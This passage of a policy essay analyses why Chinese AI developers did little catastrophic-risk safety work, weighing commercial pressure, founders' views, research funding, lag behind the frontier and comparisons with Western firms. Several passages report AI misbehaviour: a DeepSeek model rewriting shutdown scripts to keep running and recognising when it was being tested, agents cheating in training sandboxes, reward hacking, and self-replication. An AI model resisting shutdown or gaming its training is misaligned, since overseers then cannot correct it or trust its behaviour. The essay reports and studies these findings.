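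However, the survey question is about products. Most people would probably say that cars have more benefits than drawbacks, but they still want crash tests. The public also doesn't set research budgets at DeepSeek. Nathan Lambert's impression that few researchers at Chinese labs had opinions on long-term social risks is more relevant, though it comes from one round of visits. Asking staff at Chinese and American developers the same question about severe risks would provide better evidence.

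The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) says that AI doomsday warnings feel remote and Western to many people in China. It also suggests Beijing might deal with a rogue AI by switching it off, shutting down the internet and rounding up those responsible. That second point concerns what the state can do rather than national temperament. Someone confident in these measures might change their mind after a model had copied itself to servers abroad.

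*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that people everywhere feel uneasy when the world changes beyond their control, and that many Chinese researchers follow the same online debates as Western researchers. Official attitudes can also change faster than national character does. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, dates a turning point in Chinese policymakers' views on climate change to the late 2000s, and argues that they now sincerely regard it as a serious danger.

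Another problem with national character as an explanation is that Chinese organisations differ from one another and change over time. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai published a lot of safety research while DeepSeek published little, and DeepSeek's own practice changed during 2026. National character also can't explain why xAI, Meta and Mistral got the same F for existential safety as the Chinese companies.

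### What the founders said

Founders' beliefs should matter most where founders are freest to act on them, so DeepSeek is the best example. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that he remained committed to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.

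A transcript of Liang's remarks leaked in July. In *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, Feng (2026) described him as chasing an ultimate goal in AI rather than short-term gains. Online posts focused on his comments about reliance on Nvidia's chips and China's lag in AI. In *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that DeepSeek paused its second funding round because the posts had spread so widely.

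If Liang meant what he said, DeepSeek fits the claim about customers poorly. Customers had little influence over it until June 2026, yet it published almost nothing on severe risks. Commercial pressure probably didn't stop Liang from funding research on them. He may have thought that research premature, or less interesting than building better models.

In October 2026, Thorbecke pointed to a recent DeepSeek paper that lists Liang as a co-author and warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy" (*What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, 2026). The description fits the September paper on DeepSeek's training sandboxes, where agents had tried to cheat. Liang's co-authorship shows that the company's head was willing to put the problem on record, though not how much of the paper he wrote. The warning also concerned a fault that was already disrupting DeepSeek's work.

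Comparable first-hand statements by the heads of Zhipu and Moonshot are hard to find. Zhipu's signature on the Seoul commitments suggests that somebody senior took severe risks seriously in May 2024, but the company then missed the deadline for its safety framework. Qwen is a team inside Alibaba and has no founder in the same sense. The explanation therefore rests mostly on one company's founder.

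An employee's blog post suggests a different way beliefs could have mattered. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates the post, which the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote on 13 September 2026 about the race to build stronger AI. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that runs a model's calculations on chips, and expected AI to write them equally well within six months to a year. Liu argued that slowing down would achieve nothing because other companies would carry on.

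Liu feared a society in which a few companies keep the best AI for themselves. Liu wanted the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make it so. People who fear monopoly more than engineered pathogens will see open weights as a protection and a company that withholds a model as part of the danger. One viral post can't show how common this view is at DeepSeek, but if it is common, the staff may have thought about catastrophe and reached a different conclusion about how to prevent it.

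### Safety research outside the companies

The remaining claim is that Chinese companies had no community of safety researchers to learn from or hire. This was more plausible in 2023 than later. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, written when people still compared Baidu's chatbot unfavourably with ChatGPT, dismissed an official Chinese guideline on AI as public relations and claimed that nobody in China was talking about it.

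That claim was too sweeping even when it was made. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. One early voice was Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit research organisation. In 2021, he and six colleagues published a paper on the risks of AGI and how to manage them.

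Concordia AI has tracked the growth since. For *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it counted papers on the safety of large models, and of AI for science, to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. The average was nearly 15 a month over the six months to spring 2024, up from six a month over the previous seven months. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia's July 2026 report gave figures of about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026.

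Output therefore almost quadrupled in two years, but not all of it is catastrophic-risk research as defined here. Concordia's 2024 collection included papers on watermarks, deepfake detection and whether models respect Chinese values such as harmony. Alignment was the largest category, and some alignment papers would help a company sell a chatbot. On the other hand, Concordia left out safety studies of smaller models. The count also doesn't account for how fast AI research as a whole was growing.

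Concordia also identified the groups behind the papers. In 2024, it counted a group if one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors, who usually guide the work, on at least three papers. Eleven groups qualified, most of them at universities. One was ByteDance's responsible AI team, but its safety researchers were in the United States. By July 2026, Concordia counted 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities.

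Some of this work was relevant to severe risks. By spring 2024, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, had published a safety benchmark with more than 200 questions on subjects including biological and chemical harm, malware and attacks on infrastructure. A group at Tianjin University had a test for signs of power-seeking. At Peking University, Yang Yaodong's group worked on alignment, including "weak-to-strong correction," in which a weaker model learns to improve a stronger one's answers. Companies that wanted to test for severe risks could have started with published Chinese work.

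BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory are also useful to compare because neither depends on selling a chatbot. BAAI's Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models, and has called for spending as much on responding to risks as on development. Yet *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* observes that BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, began speaking publicly about safety more recently, but his institute co-authored about one in ten of the papers in Concordia's 2026 report and has done much of China's best work on dangerous-capability evaluations. BAAI's record shows that a leader's concern is not enough to produce safety research, and that an organisation can neglect such research even when it doesn't depend on customers.

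Two other institutions connect researchers to policy. Yi Zeng, one of the reviewers who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute, heads Beijing-AISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, brings together bodies such as Tsinghua University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the state think tank CAICT. It gives a platform to prominent people, including Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In 2025 the association hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at China's main AI conference, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

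The association had little power over companies. Singer and colleagues found that its main job was to represent China abroad, and that it showed few signs of testing models itself, as the American and British institutes do. They thought the government backed it mainly to gain a part in global discussions. But its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, the university where Zhipu's founders worked and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin once taught. Several of the safety groups in Concordia's 2024 report were also at Tsinghua, so the leaders of both companies had very likely heard of AI safety.

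### Who pays for it

Nobody has published a total for spending on AI safety in China. EconoTimes reports that Nick Corvino, who wrote a ChinaTalk essay on the subject in October 2026, described independent safety researchers as having "basically no money." Chinese charities received 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research, but the figures don't show how much went to AI safety.

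Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. An American foundation that wants to finance a safety project in Hangzhou has to register an office in China or file the project through a Chinese partner and send the money through that partner's bank account. Corvino argues that these rules and the shortage of philanthropy favour work inside established institutions. A university group can still study deception in language models, but researchers who want to leave and start an independent watchdog can find almost no one to pay their salaries.

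These constraints haven't kept critical findings out of public view. Concordia publishes safety comparisons of 47 leading models in Chinese and English, and Cognitive Revolution noted that it seems to do so without difficulty.

Commercial safety organisations also earn income from the developers themselves. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 26 November. The two agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia tested the model for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, with and without extra safeguards.

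In one set of tests, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to keep itself running in 40% of relevant cases without the safeguards and 12% with them. Concordia warned that the model often seemed to recognise this kind of test, so the result may not carry over to ordinary use. Still, the developer paid for research whose absence few of its users would have noticed. If "0813" in the model's name stands for 13 August, the results came about 15 weeks after that version.

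Investors could also have paid for such work or made it a condition of their money. In September 2026 Zhang Hongjiang, a partner at the Chinese venture firm Source Code Capital, said that the world was investing far too little in keeping AI under control, according to Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026). But an investor can voice concern publicly without writing it into a contract, and most of DeepSeek's outside investors had no vote.

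### Missing people or missing jobs

More elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States, according to Stan (2026), *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*. So if Chinese companies were short of safety specialists, they could have trained some.

*RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) gives the best available estimate, which is that each of the main developers has only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. CMLKevin and Sun run a safety community in China whose courses attract employees of these companies. They don't explain how they got the figure, and they had a reason to stress the shortage because they were looking for funding and partners. The estimate probably leaves out most of the people who do preference tuning, since ten people could hardly have done all the work in the companies' technical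 reports.

From conversations with employees, they concluded that the work was neglected because project leads want senior researchers on capabilities and companies widely see slower development as too costly. The neglected work was finding flaws that let models cheat in training. Two thirds of the tasks in one training set released by Xiaomi leaked information through the logs that record changes to code. Fixing such flaws makes the product better, so companies seem to have understaffed even safety work that customers would pay for.

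The companies seem to have lacked someone inside who could secure staff and computing time for safety work and, if necessary, delay a release. Ignorance is a weak explanation for their record, because DeepSeek and Alibaba signed a safety pledge in December 2024, Chinese universities were publishing on safety every week, and employees were taking courses in it. Lack of money is also a weak explanation, at least by 2026. Twenty safety researchers at an assumed cost of 2 million yuan each would cost 40 million yuan a year, less than 0.1% of what DeepSeek raised in June.

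But this explanation is then hard to separate from commercial pressure. If project leads keep their best people on capabilities because they fear losing customers to a rival, the lack of safety staff is partly a result of the market. Hiring records would help tell the two apart. Safety posts left open for months would suggest a shortage of specialists, while trained specialists who couldn't find posts would suggest a lack of interest from companies. Existing accounts conflict. CMLKevin and Sun say companies lack access to safety talent, while Corvino says there are few established full-time jobs for independent researchers. Both could be right if the specialists don't want to work for developers, or if developers want a narrower kind of engineer.

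Defenders of the community explanation can reply that ideas take years to move from universities into companies. A student who started a five-year doctorate in autumn 2023, when Concordia was counting six papers a month, would finish in 2028 and then need a few more years to become senior enough to delay a product launch. In the United States, people worried about catastrophe were already working at OpenAI in 2017. On this view, the Chinese record up to mid-2026 is roughly what to expect from a community that started later, and companies will probably add safety staff gradually. ByteDance had a new safety department by October 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

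The companies' locations give this reply only weak support. Concordia found in 2024 that the safety groups were mainly in Beijing and Shanghai, so one might expect companies in Beijing to have done more than those in Hangzhou. Zhipu, in Beijing, did better than DeepSeek but no better than Alibaba, both in Hangzhou. Four companies are too few to settle the question.

DeepSeek's assessment is a bigger problem for the reply. The company published nothing on the five main risk areas when it released V4 in the spring, but by late November it had a detailed outside evaluation. A doctoral programme could not have trained new experts in that time. DeepSeek hired Concordia, which already had the expertise, and might have done so earlier if Liang had wanted to. Yet Concordia had spent years building that expertise. The research community probably explains how DeepSeek could act so quickly in 2026 better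 than it explains why the company decided to act.

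## The case that distance from the capability frontier explains the gap

DeepSeek may have waited until 2026 to commission an outside assessment because its managers thought its earlier models added little to existing dangers. A company that trails the leaders can reason that its models are too weak to help anyone cause mass harm. Even if that is wrong, an attacker could already use a stronger model from another company, so one more release may add little risk. Testing also takes chips and engineers that the company could use to catch up.

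A model's capability is distinct from its rank among other models. GPT-4 led the world in March 2023 but was weak by the standards of 2026. A Chinese model of 2026 could be far stronger than GPT-4 and still trail the leaders.

### How far behind Chinese models were

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model that led the index between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

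DeepSeek's V3.2, for example, scored 144.6 in December 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached that score at the end of March, eight months earlier. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, scored 154.0, or 9.4 points more than V3.2. According to Epoch AI, the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that gap also equals about eight months of progress. V3.2's score is uncertain by roughly three points either way, which could shift the estimate by two or three months.

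The best measure for 2026 compares open-weight models with closed ones, which is a fair proxy for the Chinese lag because the strongest open models were mostly Chinese. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months between January and May, up from three months in their institute's October 2025 analysis. The average gap was 8 points, which would have equaled about seven months of progress at the earlier pace, so the frontier had probably been rising faster than usual.

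CNAS put China's lag at three to 12 months. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a performance gap of 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). That percentage can't be converted into months without knowing how fast the scores were rising.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 then came close to the leaders in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported a day after K3's announcement that both Moonshot and an independent index ranked it third. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. So the gap had both narrowed and widened at times, and by mid-2026 it was a matter of months.

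### Scarce chips

Since 2022, US export controls have limited Chinese companies' access to the best AI chips. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe the effects, based on conversations at July's World AI Conference in Shanghai. Practitioners said Huawei's chips were roughly two generations behind the leading ones. Companies still trained their strongest models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, through partners outside China. Moving a model to Huawei's chips also takes engineers' time.

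The controls could reduce safety work by keeping Chinese models further behind, which weakens the case for testing them. They also leave companies with fewer chips, so each hour spent on tests takes away more progress. Several people at the conference argued that developers short of computing power cut corners, and that the US government would supply more chips if it cared about safety. These speakers were not neutral, because they also wanted the restrictions lifted.

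Basic tests don't need many chips. Concordia AI assessed DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 through the API, as an ordinary customer could, and a developer has far more computing power than an outside evaluator. Chip scarcity better explains the absence of work that requires training many versions of a model or running agents for days.

Graylin and colleagues also report that Chinese developers generally treated safety as a compliance duty, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. If a lack of chips had been the main obstacle, one would expect reports of tests that staff wanted to run but couldn't.

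### What outside tests found

If Chinese models had been harmless, their developers' lack of interest would have been reasonable. Researchers in China have tested this directly.

In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Claude and GPT, in seven areas, among them cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. The laboratory used a framework it had written with Concordia AI, in which a yellow line gives early warning and a red line marks an intolerable risk. Some models crossed a yellow line, but none crossed a red line.

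Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, reports in his newsletter *Import AI 422* that no model could complete a cyberattack from start to finish. But all the frontier models beat human experts on written tests that stand in for hazardous biological and chemical knowledge, and most models complied with openly harmful chemistry requests. In the self-replication experiments, the researchers found the greatest risk in the Qwen models, which they described as having intermediate capability and insufficient safety constraints. A developer behind the frontier can therefore have a more dangerous model than the leaders if the leaders have better safeguards.

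CNAS reports a similar biological result for DeepSeek's R1, which scored 38.6% on a virology test where the human average was 22.6%. High scores on such tests make it hard for a developer to assume, without checking, that its model is harmless. They don't prove that the model could help someone make a weapon, since laboratory work also takes equipment, materials and practice.

Concordia AI has run repeated tests since late 2025. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform initially covered 15 leading Chinese and Western developers and four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. For each area, it measures what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and calculates a risk index. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports the results for the third quarter of 2025.

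| Area | Rise in the highest risk index over the previous year |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 31% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |
| Loss of control | 50% |

The GPT and Claude models had low risk indices throughout, although some were among the most capable. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in the cyber, biological and chemical areas. That fall suggests their developers improved some safeguards before they published much about severe risks. Safeguards were still poor across the industry. On one set of harmful biology requests, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time.

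Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. It launched a second version of its risk-monitoring platform on 19 July. In the August update, risk indices had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The platform also covers Western developers, so those models may not include a Chinese one. Some of the rise could also come from changes to the tests between versions.

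In its November assessment, Concordia AI compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 with Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and the model's own April predecessor. V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and best open models in all five areas tested. DeepSeek could fairly say that stronger models existed, but this one was not harmless. It could help users find and exploit software flaws, though it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself, and it exceeded the human baseline on selected biology tests.

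### Companies that tested weaker models

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had outside experts test whether it could help with dangerous chemicals or copy itself. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored almost 19 points higher, yet the Future of Life Institute found no mention of such tests for V4, its more capable successor.

Safety frameworks also came early in the West. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published one by August 2024, when METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, first compared such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), an update of that study, reports that all the policies in the first comparison had capability thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of that summer,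 scored 130.0 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek passed that score by January 2025, when R1 reached 139.3, but it didn't publish its own policy until December 2026. Chinese models trailed by about seven months on average, so a lack of capability can't explain why DeepSeek's policy came at least 28 months after the first American ones.

Defenders of the distance explanation can reply that the American companies led the field or expected to. When OpenAI released GPT-4, nobody had experience with a public model that strong, so any new danger would have come from OpenAI. A company seven months behind can watch what happens after others release models as capable as its next one. If nothing terrible happens, it has some evidence, without any work of its own, that its next model will be safe too.

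The reply has some merit, but it fits DeepSeek poorly. Liang Wenfeng told investors that he was committed to building AGI, and a company that hopes to lead needs to know how to test a dangerous model before it has one. If Liang didn't expect to lead soon, or thought the tests could wait, his beliefs help explain the gap, along with the company's distance from the frontier.

Companies with little prospect of leading have also published frameworks. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with one, none of them Chinese. The twelve included Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. These examples show that a company could be behind and still write down what it would test and when it would stop. They don't show that the companies did much testing, because a framework requires little of a company whose models are far below its thresholds.

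### Open weights below the frontier

The argument that a weaker model adds little risk holds only if attackers can use the stronger one. Often they can't, because the developer of a closed model can refuse requests and ban accounts. A weaker open model may then be the best one available to them.

In this example with invented numbers, 100 groups each attempt an attack, and each has a 1% chance of success without AI. A leading closed model would raise that to 10%, but its safeguards stop 95 of the groups from getting help. A Chinese company is about to release a weaker open model that would give any group a 6% chance.

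| What the groups can already use | Expected successes before the release | After | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading model without safeguards | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The leading model with safeguards | 1.45 | 6.2 | 4.75 |
| The leading model with safeguards, and an open model that gives a 5% chance | 5.25 | 6.2 | 0.95 |

In the second row, the five groups that get past the safeguards each have a 10% chance of success and the other 95 each have a 1% chance, so the expected number of successful attacks is 1.45. After the open model is released, those 95 groups each have a 6% chance, and the expected number rises to 6.2. The open model more than quadruples the expected number of successful attacks even though it is weaker than the leader.

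An open release is most usefully compared with the best model that attackers can already run without restrictions. DeepSeek applies much the same reasoning in its release tiers, which start from the strongest open-weight models. By this standard, the Chinese companies were often at the frontier. Kimi K3 was by far the largest open-weight model when Moonshot announced it, and Moonshot had no obvious excuse for skipping the tests based on an American company's open release.

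The last row of the table doesn't show how small increases in risk add up across releases. If five open releases each raised the chance of success by one percentage point, each would add 0.95 expected successes. Every developer might call its own change small, but together they would add 4.75. DeepSeek seems to recognise this, since its risk policy requires it to record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one.

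Nobody can recall an open model, so it can also become more dangerous after release as users retrain it or connect it to better tools. Those users also do without the developer's server-side safeguards. In Concordia AI's tests of V4 Pro 0813, attacks that adapted to the model's defences lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and adding safeguards of this kind recovered between 18 and 47 points. The gain was largest in biology, where the tests had also found one of the main misuse concerns. Concordia AI concluded that a less capable model doesn't necessarily carry less risk once people can use it.

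Managers may still have compared their models only with the leading American ones. If so, distance would help explain the neglect, even though the reasoning was mistaken.

### When safeguards should appear

If distance from the frontier is the main cause of the gap, a company should add safeguards as its models approach dangerous levels of capability, whatever its customers or the law require. Among companies that sell to similar customers under the same rules, the one with the most dangerous model should act first. Its first safeguards should address the danger its model is closest to causing. If the model is good at cyberattacks but poor at biology, for instance, cyber tests should come before biological ones.

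A model can be close to the leaders without being close to a dangerous level, so the early evidence is hard to interpret. R1 came within about three points of OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, a month after o1's full release, and DeepSeek published no weapons evaluation. Defenders can say that neither model was dangerous enough to justify one. This is much harder to argue for mid-2026, after multiple models had crossed Concordia AI's threshold.

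The response wasn't immediate even then, since Graylin and colleagues found loss of control largely missing from developers' priorities in July, when Kimi K3 was only days old. A company needs some months to hire evaluators, run tests and agree on a policy, so safeguards in the autumn would still fit the prediction. But a model that alarms its own developer may alarm officials and large customers in the same month. To separate the explanations, one would need to know whether the company began preparing before officials or customers asked it to.

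## Western developers under similar commercial pressure

Meta, xAI and Mistral compete for users and business customers much as the Chinese companies do, but under different governments. Unlike Anthropic, none of them grew out of a community of safety researchers. If commercial pressure alone made Chinese developers neglect catastrophic risk, these three should have neglected it about as much.

Western developers are only roughly comparable to Chinese ones. Meta earns most of its money from advertisers, so most people who use its chatbot aren't its paying customers. Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023 by former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers, is more like DeepSeek because it publishes the weights of its best models. xAI is harder to compare because its founder, Elon Musk, called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014 and told a jury in 2026 that it could kill everyone.

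### The grades side by side

The table gives the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades, with its December 2025 grades in brackets. Mistral was first included in July.

| Domain | Meta | xAI | Mistral | Zhipu | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ (D) | D- (D) | F | F (D+) | F (D) | F (D) |
| Current harms | D- (D+) | F (F) | F | C- (D) | C- (D+) | D- (D+) |
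| Safety frameworks | C- (D+) | D (D+) | F | D- (D-) | D- (F) | F (F) |
| Existential safety | F (F) | F (F) | F | F (F) | F (F) | F (F) |
| Governance | D+ (D) | F (D) | F | F (D) | D- (D+) | F (D) |
| Information sharing | D+ (D-) | D (C) | D- | D (C-) | D (D+) | D- (C-) |
| Overall score | 1.32 (1.10) | 0.65 (1.17) | 0.33 | 0.88 (1.12) | 0.87 (0.98) | 0.47 (1.02) |

In July the three Western companies averaged 0.77 overall and the three Chinese companies 0.74. This fits the demand explanation, although scores varied widely within both groups.

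All six developers failed existential safety, but these grades are weak evidence of differences between developers, because even Anthropic and OpenAI got only a D+.

The institute's count of research papers that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from AI is more useful here. From 2023 to May 2026, Meta published nine, Alibaba published four, and xAI, Mistral, Zhipu and DeepSeek published none. If being near safety researchers were enough to get a company working on severe risks, xAI and Mistral should have published more than Alibaba. Mistral's founders had even worked near such researchers, since Google DeepMind was publishing a good deal of safety research.

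### Harms that people notice

Zhipu and Alibaba beat all three Western companies on current harms, but the Western companies did badly for different reasons.

The institute had no benchmark results for Meta's flagship, Muse Spark. Reviewers marked the company down for its record on children's safety, which had led to a $375 million jury finding, and for chatbots that acted as sexual companions. They gave xAI a failing grade because people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of real people, including minors. Grok 4.3 did about as well as or better than DeepSeek's V4 Pro on most of the safety benchmarks. Mistral did poorly on the benchmarks. Its model scored 40% on AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that break typical laws and company policies, while the other models with results scored between 77% and 94%.

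This is a problem for the weak form of the claim, that commercial demand is enough to produce well-behaved products. The users who asked Grok for those images got what they wanted, but the people in the images weren't the users. Mistral's case is more ambiguous. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the company replied that businesses decide how to fine-tune its open models and can add their own controls. If its customers want that control, a model that rarely refuses may be a well-designed product even though it scores badly on refusal tests.

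Regulation probably helped the Chinese companies. The institute credited all three with watermarking because a binding national standard requires them to label AI-generated content, and it found no watermarking at xAI or Mistral. But DeepSeek is subject to the same standard and got the same D- as Meta, so the labelling rule can't explain the whole difference.

Zhipu's GLM 5.1 had the highest AIR-Bench score of any model, at 94%. But on XSTest, which checks whether a model can be safe without becoming unhelpful, it scored only 0.46 out of 1, while every other model scored at least 0.75. GLM 5.1 probably refuses a lot of harmless requests. Customers dislike that, so customer demand is unlikely to be the source of its caution.

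The same model refused almost none of the questions in a set about dangerous virology. The institute calls the score on this test a refusal rate but averages it with scores from tests where lower is better, so it is presumably the share of questions a model answered. On that reading, GLM 5.1 answered 98%, and the DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral models answered nearly all of them. Grok 4.3 answered only 44%, close to Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

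A developer that trained for the subjects Chinese officials test would probably produce a model that refuses most requests on a test based partly on regulations but answers questions about pathogens. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also answered nearly all the virology questions, although Google has a safety framework and faces no Chinese filing test for Gemini. Neither having a safety framework nor being free of the filing test settles how a model handles virology.

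### How far to trust small gaps

Among the five lower-ranked companies that appear in both the December and July editions, overall scores moved by an average of 0.33 points. Some of this movement reflects real changes, but its size is a reason not to read much into smaller gaps between companies. Alibaba's lead of 0.22 over xAI could easily disappear in the next edition, and Zhipu's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba is too small to be meaningful.

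Some of the differences between Chinese and Western companies are also new. In December, Zhipu had a better grade for risk assessment than Meta or xAI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had the same grade as Meta for current harms, and Zhipu had a lower one. Only Meta and xAI's lead over the Chinese companies on safety frameworks appears in both editions.

Some of the change in grades comes from changes in the Index itself. For July, the institute added two indicators to current harms, one for major incidents and one for military use. Two reviewers left the panel and one joined. Meta answered the institute's survey after skipping it in December, and its information sharing grade rose from D- to D+. xAI answered in December but not in July, and its grade fell from C to D. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether a C- reflects agreement or an average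 of a B and an F.

Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. This could make all the grades harsher without favouring Western or Chinese developers. Mistral objected that the grading approach penalises open models, but if so, it would also hurt DeepSeek and Zhipu.

Letter grades can also make a large difference look small. On safety frameworks, xAI received a D and Zhipu and Alibaba each received a D-, although xAI had published a framework and the other two had none.

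### Why Meta and xAI published frameworks

The order of events helps in judging whether the law made Meta and xAI write their frameworks.

| Date | Law or pledge | Company framework |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Meta, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu sign the Seoul commitments | |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | |
| February 2025 | Seoul deadline for publishing a framework | Meta's first version; xAI's draft |
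| July 2025 | EU publishes its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Meta's version 1.1 |
| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | xAI's final version |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | |
| April 2026 | | Meta's version 2 |
| August 2026 | EU can begin fining developers of general-purpose models | |
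| January 2027 | RAISE Act takes effect | |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's law is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. In 2026, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which would add a yearly independent audit.

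The first frameworks came out months before any of these state laws was signed, so the laws can't have required them. The Seoul pledge better explains the timing. Meta published just before the pledge's deadline, and xAI released its draft within days of it. But Mistral and Zhipu made the same pledge and published nothing, so signing wasn't enough to ensure that a company published a framework.

European law may also have played a part, since the EU AI Act was already in force and companies knew when its duties would begin. xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU Code and published its final framework 18 days after the Act's duties began. Meta was not eager to comply. It refused to sign the Code, and it had lobbied to weaken the Act and opposed earlier Californian safety legislation.

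Mistral signed the whole Code but still had no public framework in June 2026. This doesn't prove that regulation failed, because the Code has companies report to the EU's AI Office, and Mistral may have given officials documents that the public can't see. SB 53 does require publication, but only from developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Mistral probably fell below those limits.

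Anthropic's two sets of safety rules are the best evidence that law affects which risks companies examine. The EU Code lists four risks that every signatory has to consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance covers all four, while its voluntary policy sets no thresholds for cyberattacks or manipulation. Meta, which rejected the Code, has no category for manipulation in its framework and ran no manipulation tests on Muse Spark.

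Meta added loss of control to its framework in April 2026, three months after SB 53 took effect. But it had also changed its AI leadership. Alexandr Wang, who had warned that superintelligence could help rogue actors make bioweapons, became chief AI officer in 2025, and the prominent sceptic Yann LeCun left that November. Meta's Muse Spark model was also more dangerous than its earlier ones. Meta couldn't rule out that, without safeguards, the model would substantially help with a chemical or biological attack. It kept the model's weights closed, after years of releasing open models. Any of these changes could have led Meta to take severe risks more seriously.

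A published framework may not change much inside a company. xAI's framework sets numerical thresholds for some risks but does not specify who decides whether to release a model, and it allows the company to judge that the benefits outweigh a bad test result. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers considered the thresholds "effectively non-binding." There is also no public evidence that a customer asked Meta or xAI to write a framework.

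### Companies founded on concern about AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sell to many of the same customers as Chinese developers but do much more safety work, including more testing for dangerous capabilities. The institute counted 46 relevant research papers from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI. The founders of all three had talked about the dangers of advanced AI, which suggests that founding ideas influence how much safety work a company does.

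Google and Meta are the closest pair, since both are large American advertising companies subject to the same state laws. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said the biggest risk could be missing out. But in 2014 Google bought DeepMind, whose founders took extreme risks seriously, and DeepMind later published more than four times as many of these papers as Meta. Google also had stronger models than Meta for much of this period, so Meta's distance from the frontier could explain some of the difference.

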